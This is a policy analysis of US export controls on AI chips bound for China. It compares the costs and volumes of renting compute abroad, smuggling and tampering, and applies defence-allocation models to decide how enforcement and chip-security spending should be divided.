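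SemiAnalysis compares the number of chips that leave factories with the number that data centres outside China appear to have installed, and finds many missing. This method can detect smuggling that never reaches a court. But a missing chip might also be in a warehouse or in a data centre that SemiAnalysis doesn't know about.

The $11 billion figure comes from customs records. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there. This is mainly because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. Nanos and colleagues use prices to tell AI servers from ordinary ones. Servers that came through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary machines.

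They call these public statistics "infallible", which is too strong. The customs category includes both AI servers and other servers, and an average price can't show how many of each there were. The United States also allowed some H200 sales to China in 2026, and Chinese customs would record those Taiwanese-made chips the same way as smuggled ones. If all $11 billion went on eight-chip servers at $400,000 each, it would have bought 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips.

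That figure leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Nanos and colleagues also suspect that the largest source of re-exported chips is the United States, which would make the lack of checks on domestic sales more serious.

There is less evidence about the volume of rentals. BIS gave no figure when it announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since then. That would cover about 160,000 chips if the contracts were for three years at $3 per chip-hour. The contract length and the price are both guesses, and some of the customers may not have been Chinese. Still, rentals may well have been similar in scale to a year of smuggling.

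### What tampering would cost

Tampering has no market price yet, so the published figures are design targets. Petrie's off-switch is meant to withstand a $1 billion attack, which would cost a buyer who wants 100,000 chips $10,000 per chip.

The $1 billion figure is uncertain because Petrie has not built the chip. An attacker might break into it for far less, or might spend the full amount and fail.

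A buyer who wants a hardened chip inside China must also pay to smuggle it. If hardening added $10,000 per chip, the price of smuggled chips would rise only by whatever middlemen couldn't absorb. With premiums of $37,500 or more, they may be able to absorb much of it.

### The routes compared

The table combines these figures with others from court cases. "Added cost" means how much more each chip costs over three years than it would cost an unrestricted customer. A rental premium of ten cents an hour would add about $2,600.

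| Route | Added cost per chip | Volume | Delay | Main risk to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting abroad before the rule | Close to zero, because it needed no licence | Perhaps 160,000 chips in contracts since delayed or cancelled (AIAIAI.FYI, December 2026, converted above) | Short if chips were free | The provider cuts the connection |
| Renting abroad below the threshold | Close to zero | About 760 H100s per site or linked group (Morrison Foerster, November 2026, converted above) | Short if chips are free | BIS lowers the threshold |
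| Renting abroad above it, with a licence | Legal work and waiting | Depends on how many licences BIS approves | Unknown, as the rule is new | BIS refuses or sets conditions |
| Renting abroad above it, through a front | Unknown, but now includes the risk of penalties | Unknown | Time to set up the front | Discovery and loss of access |
| Using a data centre in the United States | Close to zero where space exists | Limited by chips and electricity | Years if the buyer has to build | Congress changes the law |
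| Smuggling | About $20,000 (Financial Times, July 2025); $37,500 or more (Downing, November 2026, converted above) | Perhaps 220,000 chips in 2026 (Nanos and colleagues, December 2026, converted above) | One alleged scheme moved about 13,000 chips in under a month (Department of Justice, on April and May 2025) | Seizure and prosecution |
| Tampering | $10,000 for 100,000 chips if a design met its target (Petrie, 2025), plus the cost of getting the chip | No known large-scale cases | Time to find a weakness | A later update or inspection exposes it |

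The figures for smuggling and tampering are too rough to show which of the two is cheaper. Renting is cheaper than smuggling by a margin that most of the errors in the figures would not reverse. For smuggling to have been cheaper than renting in July 2025, Chinese customers would have had to pay about 75 cents an hour more than other customers to rent the same chip, every hour for three years.

### Which route sets the floor

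Before November 2026, renting compute abroad was probably the cheapest way around export controls, and it added almost nothing to a buyer's costs. Neither tamper-resistant chips nor a crackdown on smuggling would have made it more expensive. This supports the cheapest-route argument for the largest group of buyers, those who wanted ordinary commercial computing power and could use it remotely.

The main objection is that other buyers in the same period bought a great many smuggled chips and paid $20,000 extra for them. They can't all have overlooked a cheaper option. Some needed the chips in China because their work was secret or they didn't want to send their data abroad. Others probably couldn't find enough chips to rent. For these buyers, smuggling was the cheapest workable route, and location checks on new chips could already have raised its price.

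The rule has not yet ended the old rental arrangement. Existing customers can keep their rented chips until 17 February, and small customers can keep theirs after that. A laboratory that wants 500 H100s faces almost the same minimum cost as before.

For a company that wants tens of thousands of connected chips, the cheapest route now is probably a data centre in the United States, if it can get one. If BIS approved most applications, licensed rentals abroad would cost little more, and the rule would have added paperwork without raising the lowest available price much. The rule's effect on large buyers therefore depends on BIS's approval rate and on whether Congress stops them from using American data centres.

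If both of those routes close or fill up, large buyers will have to choose between renting through fronts and smuggling. Renting is probably cheaper, at least at first, because fronts cost little to set up and a data-centre operator with empty racks and loans to repay has a strong reason to accept a doubtful customer. For renting to cost as much as smuggling, BIS would have to ensure that using a front adds at least $37,500 per chip, or about $1.40 an hour.

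Chip security would matter more if SemiAnalysis is right that Chinese developers will move training into China. They would then need chips inside the country, and Huawei can't make enough. More of the demand would go to smugglers, and location checks can detect their shipments.

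## How to divide the spending

A government that wants to raise the minimum cost of evading the controls should first spend on making the cheapest route more expensive. Once that route costs as much as the next cheapest, the government should spend on both, adding other routes in the same way. Each route should get only enough to keep its cost level with the others, which can mean very unequal spending.

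### The rule for a fixed budget

In the earlier example, remote access cost 5, tampering 8 and smuggling 10, in thousands of dollars per chip. Suppose that adding 1 to a route's cost takes $10 million for remote access, $20 million for tampering and $40 million for smuggling. These prices are also invented. A government with $100 million would then:

1. spend $30 million raising remote access from 5 to 8, level with tampering;
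2. spend $60 million raising both from 8 to 10, level with smuggling;
3. spend the last $10 million on all three, which raises the floor to about 10.1.

Remote access gets about $51 million in total, tampering $43 million and smuggling $6 million. The table compares this split with other ways to spend the same money.

| Use of the $100 million | Remote access | Tampering | Smuggling | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
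| All on hardening chips | 5 | 13 | 10 | 5 |
| All on smuggling | 5 | 8 | 12.5 | 5 |
| All on remote access | 15 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| A third on each | 8.3 | 9.7 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Cheapest route first | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

In general, let sᵢ be the starting cost of route i and kᵢ the price of adding 1 to it. Reaching a floor of f costs:

budget = k₁ × max(0, f − s₁) + … + kₙ × max(0, f − sₙ)

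The government picks the highest f it can afford. Routes that already cost more than f get nothing.

A barrier can warrant more money when it is more expensive to strengthen. If hardening cost $60 million per unit instead of $20 million, the highest achievable floor would fall from 10.1 to 9, but hardening's share of the spending would rise from $43 million to $60 million. An official who funded only the programme with the most improvement per dollar would put everything into remote access and leave the floor at 8.

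The government doesn't have to spend the whole budget. In this example, raising the floor costs $10 million per unit for the first three units, $30 million per unit for the next two, and $70 million per unit after that. If each unit is worth $50 million to the government, it should stop when the floor reaches 10 and keep the last $10 million. If buyers could lawfully get as many H200s as they wanted at an added cost of 7.5, it should stop when the floor reaches 7.5, after spending $25 million.

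Measures against front companies need a separate calculation because buyers use fronts for both renting and tampering. Making fronts $1,000 more expensive would replace $30 million of spending on those two routes, so doing it for $15 million would save $15 million.

### When officials are unsure of the costs

Getting the order of the routes wrong could waste the whole budget, as in the rows with a floor of 5. Learning the order costs little by comparison. If the government spent $5 million on research into prices and volumes, the other $95 million would still raise the floor to 10.07, compared with 10.14 for the full $100 million.

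Some uncertainty will remain, and analysts of terrorism have studied how to divide spending despite it. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) criticises earlier models for concentrating the money on one or a few targets. Although a smallpox attack would be terrible, nobody would spend the entire US security budget on preventing one, because terrorists may have no access to the virus.

In Bier's model, a defender divides money between two assets, and an attacker who can see the defences attacks one of them. An attack on asset i succeeds with probability pᵢ, which falls as the defender spends more on that asset. Success is worth aᵢ to the attacker, who chooses a target by comparing a₁p₁ with a₂p₂. The defender doesn't know a₁ or a₂ and can only estimate how likely each attack is. If it is best to spend something on both assets, the defender should divide the money so that the last dollar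 spent on each prevents the same expected loss.

For chips, the last dollar spent against each route should raise the expected floor by the same amount. That amount depends on the chance that the route is the cheapest and on how much a dollar raises its cost. The table uses the earlier chances of 70, 10 and 20 percent.

| Route | Price of adding $1,000 | Chance of being cheapest now | Expected gain from the next $10 million | Chance of being cheapest once gains are equal |
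|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | $10 million | 70% | $700 | 14% |
| Tampering | $20 million | 10% | $50 | 29% |
| Smuggling | $40 million | 20% | $50 | 57% |

At first, spending $10 million on remote access raises the expected floor 14 times as much as spending it on either other route. As remote access gets more expensive, it becomes less likely to be the cheapest route, so further spending on it gains less. The gains are equal across routes when each route's chance of being cheapest is proportional to the cost of obstructing it, as in the last column. Another $10 million then adds about $143 to the expected floor whichever route it goes to, and from that point every route should get some of any new money. Smuggling remains the most likely to be cheapest because it costs the most to obstruct.

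A small budget may never reach that point. Bier finds that leaving an asset undefended is more likely to be right when money is tight and the assets differ widely in value. Bier criticises a formula that guaranteed every US state 0.75 percent of certain federal anti-terrorism grants, regardless of its risk. Guaranteeing every chip-control programme a share of the budget would repeat that mistake.

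An asset can also be too secure in this model, because defending it pushes attackers towards something more valuable. *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, which builds on the same model, counts deflecting attacks to less important targets as one of a defender's aims. The chip equivalent would be to leave renting slightly cheaper than smuggling, since a cloud company can cut off a tenant but nobody can recall a smuggled chip. If the government in the example stopped raising remote access at 9.9, the floor would be about $200 lower, but buyers would stay on the route the government can most easily shut down.

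Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in a later paper also called *Choosing What to Protect*, find that the defender prefers to make its allocation public. A barrier can't deter buyers who don't know about it. The cocaine simulation seemed to favour secrecy, since random policing worked much better than policing the same routes every time. A government can combine the two approaches by publishing how much it spends on each route and keeping secret which warehouses it will inspect.

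Not every buyer can switch routes. Zhuang and Bier (2007) study how to divide spending between defenses against terrorism and defenses against natural disasters. A terrorist might respond to a defense by choosing another target, but a hurricane can't. The military laboratory in the earlier table of three evaders was partly like the hurricane, because it couldn't rent and so stricter or looser policing of rentals would not have changed its choice. If the government cares most about such buyers, it should work out the division of spending for them separately, using only the routes they can use.

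### When hardware takes years

Hardened chips would take more than five years to become widespread, so a government can't wait until it needs them to start work. It can spend a little on research now and decide later whether to require the chips, which would take a larger investment. Economists call this buying an option.

Suppose research costs $100 million, and officials see a 30 percent chance that tampering will become the cheapest way to evade export controls. Requiring hardened chips would cost $900 million, mostly to chipmakers and their customers. The requirement would be worth $1.5 billion if tampering became the cheapest way and nothing otherwise.

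| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Commit to both research and a mandate now | 0.3 × $1,500m − $900m − $100m = −$550m |
| Research now and decide on a mandate later | 0.3 × ($1,500m − $900m) − $100m = +$80m |
| Do neither | $0 |

Research alone is worth funding here, but committing to a mandate now would be a costly mistake, because in 70 percent of cases the government finds that it doesn't need the mandate and saves $900 million by waiting.

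Waiting to decide also reduces the benefit of a mandate, because manufacturers keep selling unprotected chips in the meantime. If the delay cut that benefit from $1.5 billion to $1.3 billion, doing the research first would be worth only $20 million. Even then, committing now would be better only if the chance that tampering becomes the cheapest option were above about 82 percent.

The research should produce a working chip and a measurement of what it costs to break. The measurement matters as much as the chip, since Petrie's $1 billion is a design target that nobody has tested. A government could release the money in stages, first paying independent teams to attack early versions. If they broke a design for $2 million, the government could stop before paying for the rest. If the Chip Security Act passes, the Commerce Secretary's assessment two years later will have to estimate the cost of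 tampering at scale. That would be a sensible time to decide on a mandate.

### When volumes add up

If each route can supply only a limited number of chips, the floor is a poor guide to spending. The government should instead compare how many illicit chips each measure stops per dollar, after subtracting those that buyers replace through other routes.

The earlier example with capacity limits, in which buyers wanted 150,000 chips, shows why officials should compare packages of measures as well as single measures. Suppose blocking renting costs $50 million and blocking tampering costs another $50 million.

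| Measure | Cost | Chips prevented | Chips prevented per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block tampering | $50 million | 10,000 | 200 |
| Block renting | $50 million | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Block both | $100 million | 110,000 | 1,100 |

With $50 million, the government should block renting. With $100 million, it should also fund hardening, because once renting is blocked, spending $50 million on hardening stops another 60,000 chips, or 1,200 per $1 million. That is six times as many as hardening stops on its own, so an official who ranked the programmes only by what each achieves alone, then cut the worst performer, would cut hardening by mistake.

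The available figures allow only a rough comparison. BIS has asked for $179 million more for enforcement in fiscal 2027. If smugglers move about 220,000 chips a year, as customs data suggest, and the new money stopped one in ten, it would stop 22,000 chips at about $8,100 each. BIS also polices many other products, so not all of that money would be spent on chips. The Chip Security Act would cost the federal government about $2 million a year, so it would match that cost per chip by stopping only about 250 chips a year. However, the $2 million leaves out most of what chipmakers and data centres would spend.

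### Who pays for each barrier

In practice, taxpayers, chipmakers, cloud companies and partner governments each pay for their own barriers, whereas the analysis so far has assumed that one government pays for everything. BIS can't, for example, take money from Nvidia's engineering budget and spend it on an agent in Singapore.

This can make public money useless past a certain point. Suppose chipmakers have to pay for hardening in the example, and they refuse. Tampering stays at 8, so the government gains nothing by spending more than $30 million. If chipmakers instead spend $60 million, they raise tampering to 11, and the government's $100 million is exactly enough to raise the other two routes to 11 as well. The government may therefore get more from a grant or a rule that makes chipmakers act than from spending the remaining $70 million on agents.

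Complying with rules costs money that does not appear in the government's accounts. In that example, the total cost is $160 million, but a budget document would show only $100 million. Nvidia gives Fleet Intelligence away, but data centres still need staff to install it and answer questions. Rudometkin told Martin that customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now face "an entirely new layer of compliance".

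Nvidia is also paying for some enforcement. It is creating the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to the chief executive and the board, and a new vice-president leads a national-security team. The company will keep visiting customers' sites to check that products are where they should be. These visits could save BIS some work, but they don't replace BIS's own checks, because Nvidia loses sales when it finds a problem. The board has set up a committee to oversee export-control compliance, which may help if its members are willing to turn down revenue.

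Letting each party decide its own spending causes problems even when everyone is willing to pay. Bier and colleagues find that a defender does better by dividing the money centrally than by leaving each location to defend itself, because someone who protects a single location has no reason to care where the attackers go next. If BIS threatens stricter rules for countries that tolerate smuggling, Malaysia and Thailand each have a reason to be slightly stricter than the other, even if smugglers then move across the border. Cloud companies have the opposite incentive and are likely to do too little, since a provider that accepts a doubtful tenant collects the rent while others bear the harm.

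Enforcement is harder when smugglers can route chips through more countries. In Bier's model, a defender with many locations to protect can reduce successful attacks cost-effectively only if a limited number of those locations are valuable. If smugglers could use ten countries equally well, and it took $10 million to raise the cost of a route through one country by $1,000, raising it in all ten would take $100 million. The United States would probably do better to put the checks on the few companies that make and sell advanced chips, wherever the buyer is.

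### What the United States is doing

Congress is close to passing three chip measures in the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the move to include them. The House approved its version of the bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026).

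Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle among congressional leaders. He first signalled support on 3 December, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted, and signed off on including all three the same day. On 4 December, Faisal reported that leaders were expected to release the text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and McGuire expects the chip measures to become law by the end of 2026. They had not done so as of 5 December, and the final wording could still change.

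Each measure acts on a different source of computing power:

| Measure | What it would do | What it would make harder |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block other advanced-chip licences, and address Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres | Lawful purchase and renting abroad |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or stock checks for exported chips | Smuggling |
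| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chip-making equipment | Making chips in China |

Of the three, only the MATCH Act targets the supply of Chinese-made chips, which limits the value of both hardening and enforcement. McGuire says it would ban exports to China of all immersion lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML. China still imports these machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. According to Faisal, allied countries would have 150 days to match the American controls, and companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines already in China. If the Act slowed Huawei's expansion, Chinese chips would stay scarce, and every other barrier would be more valuable. But the Act depends heavily on the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies would lose the sales.

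The order of American policy roughly matches the spending rule. Renting abroad was probably the cheapest route for most buyers, and BIS acted on it in November. Smuggling comes next, and BIS funding, the Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking requirement all address it. None of these measures would initially require chips to resist tampering, which makes sense while other routes are cheaper than tampering.

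The clearest departure from the rule is in the United States itself. The cheapest way for a large Chinese company to get computing power may now be to rent it from an American data centre, but the reported measure on remote access covers data centres overseas. Nvidia says it supports legislation to write BIS's new remote-access rules into law. If that legislation covered only foreign sites, much of the money spent on preventing Chinese companies from renting overseas could be wasted.

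BIS's budget request has a similar gap. Kessler presented it in July, four months before BIS required licences for large rentals to Chinese companies. It would add $179 million for enforcement but only $11.7 million for engineers and technical experts in the licensing unit, who would mainly support enforcement cases. It would give $20 million to the programme that investigates imports for possible tariffs. BIS's licensing decisions now largely determine what renting costs a big buyer, so shifting a few million dollars of the proposed increase from agents to licensing staff could do more good.

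The defence bill can give BIS new duties, but the money for them comes from a separate spending bill. If Congress passes the defence bill but delays the spending bill, BIS will have to write tracking rules and process new licences with roughly its current staff. In that case it should probably put the November rule ahead of less urgent work on tracking standards.

Nobody has yet established how many chips have gone where. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) quotes Huang as telling the Senate hearing on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". McGuire says that senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed and did not get an answer, and wants investigators to work through the records of Nvidia and all its customers to find out which data centres received the chips. That count would be a good use of the next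 few million dollars, because how to divide several hundred million depends on the result.

### When to move the money

Officials should decide in advance which results would make them move money between tamper-resistant chips and export enforcement. Otherwise, the people running each programme can cite any result as a reason to keep their funding. For example, a rise in seizures could mean that agents are doing well or that smugglers are shipping more.

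The price of smuggled chips is more informative when officials also know roughly how many are arriving:

| Price premium | Chips arriving | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Smuggling has become harder | Check whether buyers have moved, and fund the next-cheapest route |
| Up | Up | Demand has grown, or another route has closed | Spend more against smuggling |
| Down | Up | Smuggling has become easier | Look for the new supplier and spend more against smuggling |
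| Down | Down | Buyers want fewer smuggled chips | Look at rentals, lawful sales and Chinese chips |

The November rise in black-market prices fits either of the first two rows. Without a count of arrivals, the rise isn't a good reason to shift spending.

Rental prices would show whether the new rule is working. If Chinese companies pay only ten cents an hour more than other customers, renting is still far cheaper than smuggling, and BIS should keep spending on customer checks. If the premium reaches about $1.40 an hour, renting and smuggling cost about the same, and further spending should address both. Large new leases by Chinese-owned companies in Virginia or Texas would be a reason to close the domestic gap before spending more abroad.

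Once governed chips are on sale, black-market prices will also indicate what tampering costs. A buyer who needs to unlock a smuggled governed chip will pay less for it than for an unprotected chip of the same speed. If the governed chip sells for $2,000 less, somebody can probably unlock it for $2,000 or less. If nobody will buy governed chips even at a steep discount, the protection probably works.

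Inspections can check this directly, though finding nothing proves less than it seems to. If inspectors examine n chips at random and none shows signs of tampering, they can be about 95 percent confident that the share altered is below:

3 / n

If inspectors check 300 chips and find no tampering, as many as 1 percent of all chips could still have been tampered with, which is 1,000 chips in a region with 100,000. Ruling out more than 100 would take about 3,000 inspections. Both figures again assume that tampering leaves visible traces and that the sample is random.

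Spending on tamper-resistant hardware needs an earlier trigger than spending on agents. The government could decide on a mandate when independent testers estimate that, by the time new chips could be in use, tampering will be cheaper than the other routes, even counting the cost of getting the chip. Suppose renting and smuggling are on course to cost $20,000 per chip in five years, and testers estimate that tampering will cost $12,000. The government should start then, even if inspectors have never found an altered chip.

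When inspectors find an altered chip, the response should depend on how far the method has spread. A single altered chip calls for an investigation of its owner. But if chips from several unconnected owners have the same alteration, that suggests somebody is selling the method, so each buyer no longer has to pay the full cost of developing it. Tampering could then become the cheapest option even for a laboratory that wants 500 chips. In that case, funding a software fix or a new chip design should take priority over another round of warehouse visits.
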